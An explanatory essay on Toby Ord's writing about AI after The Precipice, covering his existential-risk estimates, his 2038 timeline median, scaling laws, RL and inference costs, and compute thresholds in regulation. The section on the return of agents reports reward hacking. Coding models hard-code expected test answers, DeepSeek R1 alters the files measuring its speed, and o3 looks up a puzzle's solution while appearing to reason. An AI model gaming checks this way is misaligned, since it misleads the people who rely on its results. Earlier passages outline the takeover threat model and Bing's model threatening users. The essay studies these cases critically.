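# Toby Ord's writing on AI after The Precipice: risk estimates, scaling and AI agents

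## The 2020 estimate of AI risk and how Ord revised it

Toby Ord is a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University who previously worked at its Future of Humanity Institute. According to *Toby Ord*, his profile at Forethought, a research organisation where he is an affiliate, he has considered the effects of AI for close to two decades and has advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations. His best-known work is *The Precipice*, a March 2020 book on the catastrophes that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects, among which he ranked AI as the most dangerous. He has since returned to AI in talks and essays, first asking whether the danger had grown or shrunk, and later working out how fast the technology can advance and at what cost.

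Ord uses "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He also writes about compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first pre-trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training rewards successful attempts by strengthening whatever the model did in them. Inference is the use of the trained model, including any reasoning it writes out before it answers. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs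 a podcast, Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then spends on the job.

### The figures in *The Precipice*

For each risk in the book, Ord gave his best guess of the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, restated the main estimates as 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (AI whose aims diverge from what people want), 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. The pandemic figure almost entirely reflects engineered diseases. Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the month the book was published. He also put the total risk from all sources at about 1 in 6, so AI accounted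 for more than half of it.

Ord reached his AI estimate more by judgement than by calculation. In The Precipice, he started with a chance of about 1 in 2 that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive within the century, which he took to be the overall view of experts. If they did arrive, he wrote, it shouldn't be a shock if they inherited the future in our place. His final figure of 1 in 10 implies a chance of roughly 1 in 5 that things go irrecoverably wrong once such agents exist. Ord preferred to start with an overall impression and adjust it, though he knew that many people would rather start with a tiny probability for an unprecedented event and raise it only as hard evidence comes in. The two methods converge when there is plenty of evidence, but there is little on AI, so a critic who starts with a tiny probability can accept most of his arguments and still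 end up far below 1 in 10.

Ord's 1 in 10 is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which includes more than extinction. Michael Aird sets out Ord's definition in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020): extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. A future in which people live on under AI systems they can never displace would therefore count. The chance of extinction alone is some smaller, unstated part of the 1 in 10, so it is a mistake to report the number as a 10% chance of extinction.

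Aird also found it hard to tell which AI disasters the 1 in 10 figure covers. Ord wrote mostly about a system that seizes control, but he mentioned a slow slide into an AI-run future and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems as "other threats". If the figure leaves those out, his total for AI should be higher. Aird was also surprised by how narrow Ord's error bars were. Ord had written that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. Aird thought that even the order of magnitude might be uncertain on a subject like this.

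### What had changed by 2024

Ord gave *The Precipice Revisited* at a conference on 4 February 2024 and published the text that July. He judged that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the news on pandemics was mixed. He also picked out three developments in AI.

When Ord was writing The Precipice, game-playing agents were the leading work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities). Systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero used reinforcement learning to learn how to win whatever their opponent did. They fitted the threat that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had described and Ord had adopted, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal and outmanoeuvres everyone who tries to stop it. By 2024 language models had taken their place, and Ord pointed out that these are not inherently agents. A company might build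 a non-agentic AGI first and use it to help make agents safe, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of other AI.

The new systems' training data also reassured Ord. A model trained on about a trillion words, including novels and textbooks, has ample information about human values, whereas a Go program has none. He observed that almost all fiction shows people doing things to other people and includes judgments of what they do. The problem shifts from teaching an AI what people value to making it care. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that these were "real gifts", since nobody had steered towards language models because they were safer; they had turned out to be the easiest thing to build.

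However, language models need so much compute that nobody can run a leading AGI lab as a nonprofit or a side project any more. The labs came to depend on corporate partners, who wanted products quickly and wanted more say over the research. Ord judged the move to language models to be "quite mixed".

Ord had no such hesitation about the race to build AI. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had been competing for some years, but in 2023 the contest spread to the largest companies in the world, when Microsoft put a language model into its Bing search engine to compete with Google's main business. The model threatened a journalist and an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought it was simulating a character who wanted revenge, not that it really wanted revenge itself. Microsoft curbed the behaviour and then had a serious challenger to Google's search engine. Google responded by merging its two AI labs and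 putting their models straight into products. Ord feared that companies with less grasp of the dangers than the labs would press for riskier releases, resist regulation and make it harder for a lab to stop if it thought a system was becoming too dangerous.

Governance moved in the opposite direction. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and ChatGPT was released a month later. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, warned publicly of existential risk. That year President Biden also signed an executive order on the safety of the most advanced systems, and 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. Ord called this an amazing shift for 16 months. Much of what he listed, though, was declarations and new institutes, which show that governments had begun to take the subject seriously but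 not whether they would restrain anyone.

### Why there was no new number

Ord knew that his audience wanted updated odds but declined to give any, because he had rounded the 2020 figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. On that scale, "1 in 10" covers everything between about 3% and 32%, so the risk from AI could have doubled or halved since 2020 without changing the published figure. His verdict of "mixed" is likewise compatible with a risk of either 5% or 20%. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him in 2025 whether the number had drifted up or down, Ord answered "I'm not sure" and weighed the lucky turn in the technology against growing evidence that companies would cut corners to win.

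Some readers of the published talk thought Ord had left things out. One argued that the chips needed for advanced AI are expensive and, in principle, traceable, which slows development and gives governments a means of control. Ord had mentioned the expense only as a pressure on the labs. Another reader asked whether he had reconsidered the analysis behind his original estimates as well as the news since. That question is more fundamental, because the talk takes the 2020 figures as its baseline and covers only what has changed, so it gives anyone who rejected those figures in 2020 no reason to accept them in 2024.

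### The return of agents

One reader thought Ord's relief about agents was already out of date, replying that Anthropic had enabled its Claude models to operate a computer and that the industry was plainly heading towards agents. By 2025 Ord agreed. He told 80,000 Hours that his talk had caught the "high water mark" of the favourable changes and that some of them had since reversed.

The cause was RL, which companies had started using to train language models on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. A model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and training reinforces the chains that end in the right answer. This teaches the model to stay on track through long tasks, as an agent must. It also brings back reward hacking, an old fault of RL systems. When only the result earns a reward, a model can learn to reach it in ways the developers never intended.

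Ord and Wiblin gave several examples. Coding models that could not solve a problem had written the expected test answers directly into their programs. One company announced that DeepSeek's R1 model had made pieces of core machine-learning code far faster, in one case by roughly a hundred times. The results were spurious, and Ord recalled that in some cases the AI had altered the files that measured the speed. He found another case in OpenAI's launch material for o3. The model appeared to reason its way through a visual puzzle, but partway through the trace it had searched the web for the puzzle's text, and that search leads to a newspaper page with the solution.

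These are anecdotes about minor harms, and they don't show how often such things happen. They do show that people trying to present a system at its best could fail to notice what it had done. The return of agents also undoes one step in the 2024 argument. A language model is still "not inherently an agent", but that protected people only while companies had no strong reason to build agents out of language models. The other advantage has lasted better, because RL starts from a pre-trained model that already contains a great deal of information about human values. The open question in 2024 was whether that information guides what the model does, and rewarding results alone does little to settle it.

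### The plateau at human level

Ord also offered reassurance in the talk about the speed of progress. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability very quickly, because nothing about that range is special to a machine. Ord replied that human ability is special for language models because it is the level of the text they learn from. Training on human writing rapidly raises a model towards that level but may not take it further. Such a model could still know more subjects than any person and write faster, but "without some new approach" it might not exceed the best people in each field. If companies did find a new approach, progress beyond the human level might return to a slower pace.

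A reader objected that this hypothesis could be checked, and that the existing evidence did not strongly support the idea of a plateau. Mathematics has since provided a harder test. By July 2026 an AI system had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the largest number grows only barely faster than *n*. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord found the disproof impressive, and that it connected two areas of mathematics nobody had known were related.

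The best humans are therefore not a ceiling for AI in mathematics. The link between distant areas is also significant, because Ord had treated breadth of knowledge as a minor exception to the plateau, but such breadth may be enough on its own to produce results that no specialist would find. His prediction still holds literally, because he made it conditional on the lack of a new approach, and RL on checkable problems is a new approach. (AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player in a related way, by learning to produce immediately the moves that it had first needed a long search to find.) But his argument now offers little reassurance about mathematics, where the new approach arrived within a year of the talk.

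In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), Ord said that people go wrong when they treat proof as the whole of mathematics. Somebody also has to choose which of infinitely many true statements are worth proving, he argued, and the greatest mathematicians invent new theories, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He added that calculators once took over about half of mathematicians' daily work, and the profession carried on. Ord had not seen AI invent such theories. Wiblin expected that it soon would, and Ord granted that it might.

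The stronger argument for a plateau concerns work outside mathematics. As Wiblin summarises Ord's view, RL has worked where a computer can check an answer many thousands of times, which isn't possible for most work. An AI learning to run a café by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. For such work, the human writing that AI learns from may still determine how capable it becomes.

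### A median of 2038

Progress may be explosive in some fields and stall in others, so a forecast of when AI will transform the world has to allow for both. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay of 19 March 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for the arrival of transformative AI. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, with a 1 in 10 chance that it arrives sooner and a 1 in 10 chance that it takes longer.

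Ord sets a high threshold for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this point because it matters most for planning, since people who want to influence how AI turns out mostly need their work to have an effect before then. In the interview that July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called it "the deadline for alignment" and kept his median at 2038, but said he could not rule out nine months.

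Ord gives so wide a range mainly because well-informed people disagree. He argues that to hold a narrow forecast, you must think it very unlikely that your equals see things more clearly than you do, though this happens about half the time. Many of the forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. People associate Daniel Kokotajlo with very early dates, and his distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

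Disagreement among forecasters at any one time may even understate the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, because they could all be wrong together. Ord notes that the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year span.

Ord accepts "we don't know" as a fair summary of a range of 3 to 100 years, but not as a reason to plan around whichever date is convenient. A mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year cannot plan as though it won't. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, and he thinks governments do far too little to prepare for that. He gives nearly the opposite advice to people who already work on AI safety, who may be neglecting slow projects with large payoffs. A book or a new research field that needs five years to produce results loses only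 about a fifth of its expected value to the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

The forecast also has an implication for the 1 in 10 estimate, though Ord does not draw it in the essay. In 2020 he began from even odds that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within the century. His 2026 interval implies about a 9 in 10 chance of reaching a comparable bar, transformative AI, within a hundred years. If the chance of disaster given such AI were still 1 in 5, the overall risk would now be about 18%, not 10%. Someone who accepts the newer timeline but sees no clear change in the overall risk must therefore believe that the arrival of advanced AI is only a little more than half as dangerous as it looked in 2020.

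## What more computing power buys

Much of AI's progress since 2020 has come from adding compute, so forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive depend partly on how long that can continue. In a series of essays that began in January 2025, Ord tried to work out how much each further increase in compute improves AI's abilities.

### The price of a lower loss

Researchers measure progress in pre-training by the model's loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. In 2020 OpenAI published formulas, called scaling laws, for how the loss falls as a model gets more compute, data or parameters (another name for weights).

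In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought, Ord looked at the numbers on the axes of OpenAI's charts. He defined accuracy as one divided by loss. The exponent for compute is 0.050, so accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Turned round, the formula is

C = k × a²⁰

where C is compute, a is accuracy and k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy, which on OpenAI's chart means cutting the loss from 6 to 3, therefore takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The equivalent power is 11 for data and 13 for parameters, and Ord remarks that computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3. Better algorithms help less than one might hope. The research group Epoch AI estimated that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but that only lowers k and leaves the 20 where it was.

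Yet GPT-3 and GPT-4, which each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, were obvious improvements. Ord argues that progress has been fast per year because companies raised their spending so quickly, even though progress per unit of compute has been poor. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, early champions of scaling, saw that a large company could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had yet used. The prize was a technology that might replace more than half of human labour. Even very poor returns in accuracy can be worth the money if revenue rises much faster than accuracy.

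But the figure of a million depends heavily on how Ord measures accuracy. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. Measured by that probability, the same change is a twentyfold improvement. Loss also cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated out that floor. Their formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained, is

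L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part that no model can remove. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and the cheapest way to lower the loss is to increase N and D together so that both fractions shrink at the same rate. N then grows as the 0.45th power of compute and D as the 0.55th, and each fraction shrinks as compute to the power 0.154. Halving the removable loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 91 times the compute.

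For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, and more compute could remove only 0.25 of that. No amount of compute could halve the loss, so by Ord's measure even a nearly perfect model would seem to scale very badly. Ord also noticed that the loss curve in the Chinchilla paper bends, and concluded that returns were even worse than OpenAI's formula implied, though a floor on the loss would be enough to bend the curve that way.

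The figure of 91 isn't fixed either. A refit on other data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with both exponents at 0.353, lowers it to about 51. In tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicted the losses of large models poorly from small ones, and did worse as the gap in compute grew. But Ord's qualitative point still holds. A 70-fold increase in compute, the step between one GPT and the next, removes a little under half of the removable loss, and the step after that removes half of what is left. Loss alone doesn't show how valuable those reductions are.

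### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

By the time Ord wrote, companies had begun to scale inference as well, by letting models reason for longer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, with a chart of its scores on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. On the chart, the scores rise in a straight line as o1 uses more compute on each problem. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also published by Forethought, Ord pointed out that the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

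On that chart, the score rises from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute increases 100-fold. Raising the score by ten percentage points therefore requires a little more than doubling the compute. If a score of 20% costs $1 a problem, 30% costs about $2.15, 70% costs about $46 and 80% costs $100.

Brute force typically needs exponentially rising amounts of computing power, and Ord found a direct comparison in a 2024 paper, Large Language Monkeys, which ran a model on each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. Its curves also look straight between about 20% and 80%. A model needs around 100 attempts at a problem it gets right once in 100 tries, and ten times as many at one it gets right once in 1,000. If a test has about as many problems of the second kind as of the first, and the same holds for each further tenfold drop in the success rate, each tenfold increase in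 attempts solves a similar number of new problems.

Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but OpenAI's chart couldn't show whether it did. He wanted companies to plot brute force and human performance with their own models' results. A real advance would produce a steeper line or a higher plateau. If the curve only shifts to the left, the same performance costs less by a constant factor, which he thought less impressive when costs rise exponentially.

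### The forecast for o3

Ord applied this to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids transformed by some rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. People find them easy. In December 2024 François Chollet, who devised the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% at a lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times the compute (statement reproduced in Willison 2024). The best o1 result on Ord's chart was 32%, so many people thought AI had made astonishing progress in a few months.

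Ord objected that the high setting of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as the low setting of o1, and that OpenAI had tuned o3 for the benchmark. A puzzle cost about $3,000 at the high setting, while an untrained person would solve it for $3. (ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later raised its estimate of o3's cost about tenfold.) Ord calculated that a thousandfold gap would close in about five years, because better algorithms were cutting costs by a factor of three a year and better chips by a factor of 1.4, or about four combined. His best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human cost in under six years.

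It took less than two years. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives that model, dated 31 July 2026, a verified score of 89.0% at $0.02 a puzzle, which is 150 times cheaper than the person and 150,000 times cheaper than the original estimate for o3. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed Ord's mark with 93.0% at $1.88. "Under six years" was right, but the five-year estimate was more than three times too long. Its assumption that costs would fall fourfold per year was much further off, since they fell more than a thousandfold per year.

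The o3 figures suggest one reason. If 172 times the compute added only the last 12 points, the lower setting cost about $17 a puzzle, roughly six times the human price. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, small gains from inference are extremely expensive, and a slightly better model can make nearly all of that spending unnecessary. Ord had warned that his rate came from training and might not apply to inference.

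Companies have also worked hard on these puzzles, so costs may not have fallen as fast elsewhere. But progress on the harder ARC-AGI-2 was similar. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest GPUs. He credits many separate choices in design, inference and training, none of them decisive. Ord had played down improvements that only shift the curve to the left, but the shift on ARC-AGI-1 was more than five orders of magnitude, while climbing from 20% to 80% on a typical benchmark takes only two orders.

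### How well reinforcement learning scales

A company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord asked how much additional reinforcement learning (RL) could achieve in place of longer reasoning.

Ord also used a second chart from the o1 announcement, which plots scores against RL compute. Like the inference chart, it spans a factor of about 100, but the score rises only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Climbing from 20% to 80% therefore needs twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the RL compute compared with 100 times the inference compute. A chart from the launch of o3 supports this, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The exact figures in the two RL charts imply multiples of about 4,300 and 7,400, so Ord's 10,000 is rounded up.

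Ord also compared RL with pre-training. Each new GPT took about 100 times the training compute of the last, and estimates by Andy Jones and by Epoch AI suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, six instead of three, so a GPT-sized gain from RL alone would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

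In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord had already offered a reason for RL's weakness: in pre-training the model has something to learn from at every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Tremlett and Ord (2026) estimate that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

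A reader found a gap in this explanation. A constant handicap moves the line to the right but doesn't flatten it. The line flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Ord agreed, and pointed to the length of the reasoning. While DeepSeek trained R1, its chains of reasoning grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, so each later step of training used more compute. With growth like that, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pre-training, while Ord's figure was three times. On the reader's guess, a GPT-sized gain takes 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with a million times on Ord's figure.

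The data aren't enough to choose between them. Ord's RL curves come from two OpenAI models on versions of a single mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the first chart. He also compared o3 with GPT-5 on programming and science questions, but the comparison fits his rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, a figure he inferred. He argued only that other companies' RL probably scales no better, because their models perform about as well as OpenAI's.

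### When RL stops being cheap

Ord's claim about cost is better supported, because it needs only arithmetic. Suppose pre-training uses 1 unit of compute, and a company keeps increasing its RL compute tenfold.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

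The first two rows are Ord's illustration of the move from o1 to o3. By his exchange rate, that tenfold increase in RL improved performance as much as tripling the length of the model's reasoning. The RL increase was much better value, because it added only 9% to training compute, while longer reasoning would have tripled the cost of every answer.

In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord calculated that for RL to produce a gain as large as the one between GPT generations, xAI would have to replace each of Grok 4's 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the original, then use five years' worth of the world's electricity on training. He thought OpenAI, Google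 and Anthropic were a little behind xAI and might manage one more tenfold increase before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### Better methods and higher ceilings

The table says nothing about whether expensive RL is still worth buying, which depends on how well it works. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied that directly, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods of RL, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

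share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The possible gain is the difference between the starting score and a ceiling that varies by method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The researchers combined the best choices into a method they call ScaleRL. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

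These results weaken the idea that RL has one fixed rate of return. A larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, and had a much higher ceiling. With B at about 2, as in ScaleRL, going from a fifth of the possible gain to four-fifths takes only four times the compute. That isn't directly comparable with Ord's figure of 10,000, which covers successive models and a wider range of scores. But his long, shallow line could be made up of several steep curves, each starting from a better method or a bigger model. If so, better research can produce much of the improvement he assumed only compute could produce. The same curves also support him, since a run close to its ceiling gains almost nothing from ten times more compute. Khatri and colleagues trained just two models and tested them mainly on problems from the same collection as the training problems,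 so their ceilings may not apply to agents doing long tasks.

Another reader objected that Ord had compared RL with inference only where both work. The reader argued that an older model can't solve some problems however long it reasons, and that the purpose of RL is to raise the level at which performance stops improving with longer reasoning. By the standard of Ord's log-x essay, this would be real progress. Ord replied that most of RL's benefit still comes from making longer reasoning useful, and that somebody has to pay for that reasoning each time.

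Users may be willing to pay for the extra compute. A $100,000 run that solves an open research problem may be worth far more than any number of $100 runs that fail, in which case the cost per percentage point on a benchmark hardly matters. Ord allowed that some industrial users might pay 100 times more, though he was sceptical, and he thought most consumers couldn't pay much more than ten times the usual $20 a month. OpenAI had published charts showing its compute and revenue both tripling each year, suggesting that one caused the other. In the thread with Tremlett, Ord replied that it would be a fluke for revenue to track compute so exactly while the company moved from pre-training to RL and inference. He suspected that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.

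### Ord's 2026 clarifications and the year's results

In the same February 2026 thread, Ord softened his claim. He expected compute to remain important but to contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, and he accepted that a new way of using compute might appear. He also saw more room to scale RL than he had in October. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that companies could then afford another tenfold increase. By his own conversion rates, this roughly hundredfold increase is equivalent to a tenfold increase in inference compute, or a little under a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

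The 2026 results show no sign of the first. Besides the leap on ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Models also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, in a test that cost $26,000 to run. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% by December with a special test setup.

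Progress did not stall after Ord's October essay, although he had encouraged readers to expect it would by writing that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". He later conceded that the passage came across more strongly than he intended. But high scores don't show how much RL went into a model or what it cost. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the whole gain came from letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history, with no further training. Ord had also warned that gains on tests with checkable answers, such as these, would overstate progress elsewhere. Testing his claim about RL would require knowing how much RL compute each new model used and how well it performs with the length of its reasoning held fixed.

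## What inference scaling means for AI governance

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which Forethought published in February 2025, Ord explained why he thinks the move from bigger training runs to longer reasoning will upset many plans for governing AI. He considered what happens if pre-training stalls at about the size of GPT-4. Companies can then use extra inference at deployment, so that the model reasons for longer about each customer's question. This makes powerful AI arrive gradually and at a high price. They can also use it inside the lab, where a model's long reasoning becomes training material for the next model. This could make powerful AI arrive early and out of public view. Ord expected companies to do both, but he analyzed them separately because their effects are so different.

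### Paying for every use

Because companies pay for inference with every answer, the bill depends on how much people use the model. Leaving out post-training, Ord approximates the compute an AI system uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

where N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, d is the number of questions users ask and I is the number of tokens the model writes for each one. For a model like GPT-4 he takes N as 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 1,000, so deployment overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers. If the model reasons for 100 times as long, that happens after 100 million.

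Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that there would be millions. If each answer takes 100 times as much inference, the chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number at 1% of the speed. Ord says a model that was equally capable through pre-training alone could do 100 times as much work, but this overstates the difference. By his own rule of thumb, 100 times the inference improves a model about as much as 25 times the pre-training compute, and a model with that much pre-training would normally have five times the parameters and need five times as much compute per token. The figure is therefore closer to 5% than 1%. Even so, the completion of a powerful model would be much less of a shock.

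The first human-level systems would also be expensive. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a system on course to cost $1 an hour might cost $10,000 an hour if companies used inference to get the gains they had expected from two more GPT generations. Few employers would replace staff at that price, but safety researchers could study the system before it spread, and someone could pay for a six-hour demonstration at the UN General Assembly. Wiblin suggested that costs might fall nearly tenfold a year, so the price would take about three years to drop from $10,000 to $10. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, costs fell more than a thousandfold in a year, so the world could have much less time to prepare.

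Ord expected stolen weights to lose value for the same reason. A thief who takes a GPT-4-level model saves only the cost of training one, which was falling about fourfold a year, and must still pay to run it. People who download open weights must also pay to run them, which Ord summed up as "bring your own compute". He concluded that open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous.

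Ord's point about running costs holds for someone who wants to serve millions of users, but not for someone who needs a few very good answers. By his figures, a millionfold increase in inference on one question comes to a billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of what the model saw in training. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Ord's. They argue that inference scaling shrinks the gap between closed and open models, so malicious users can avoid a company's safeguards by turning to open ones. In their examples, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many of its own attempts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to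 2.5 times as many tokens. These are selected results, but doubling the tokens costs little, so the running costs that Ord relies on would hardly deter anyone.

Longer reasoning also means that $20 a month no longer buys everyone the same AI. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the plan with the most inference. Extra inference helps most on problems that take people a long time and have checkable answers, so a user can use 1,000 times the usual compute for a hard piece of mathematics and no extra for small talk. Ord worried more about the labs than about rich customers. He told 80,000 Hours that a company, or its government, might use a million times the normal inference on its own important work.

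Inference scaling could also change the structure of the AI industry. Software firms pay to write a program once and can then supply copies at almost no cost, which favours a few large sellers. If most of the cost of AI comes from producing each answer, selling it is more like selling hammers, where every unit costs money to make, and smaller firms have a better chance. The work can also be spread across distant sites, because chips answering separate questions don't have to exchange data constantly, as they do when training a model together. Governments would then find it harder to discover new frontier models by watching the largest data centres, or to gain influence over labs by offering quick approval for power plants.

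### How a small model passes a large threshold

Many AI rules use a training-compute threshold to pick out the few most capable models and leave the rest alone. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, used 10^26, as does SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law. Ord's rule for comparing the two kinds of compute shows how a model could stay under such a line and still match the models above it:

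effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27, because four orders of magnitude of extra inference are equivalent to 2.8 orders of pre-training. The model would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match one at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's.

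The research behind the rule gives a range of 0.5 to 1, not exactly 0.7, so the result could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. The lowest figure is still ten times the EU's threshold. Ord admits a more serious limit. Many techniques reach a plateau, often after a few orders of magnitude, beyond which more inference doesn't improve results. Most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a GPT-4-level model. Ord expected researchers to raise these plateaus quickly, and pointed out that o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI. But those are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show how far inference alone can improve either of them.

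Regulators can't easily fix the training-compute threshold by counting inference too. Ord compares the present rules to a law on automatic weapons, since training compute is a property of the model itself, whereas inference depends on how someone uses it. Heavy inference on a single question is also hard to detect, because a question given a million times the usual inference uses the same compute as a million ordinary questions. Ord suggested a second, lower threshold of about 10^24 FLOP for models trained to reason at length, though he conceded that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

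### Amplification and distillation

The simplest use of extra inference inside the lab is to make training data. A model reasons at length, and the company keeps the model's best proofs, programs or essays to pre-train the next one. The web still holds about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4 was trained on, but good text seems scarce. Court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team used a pirated library of books because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level without them. Better data would only allow pre-training to continue, though. Ord was more interested in iterated distillation and amplification, a method that might speed up progress.

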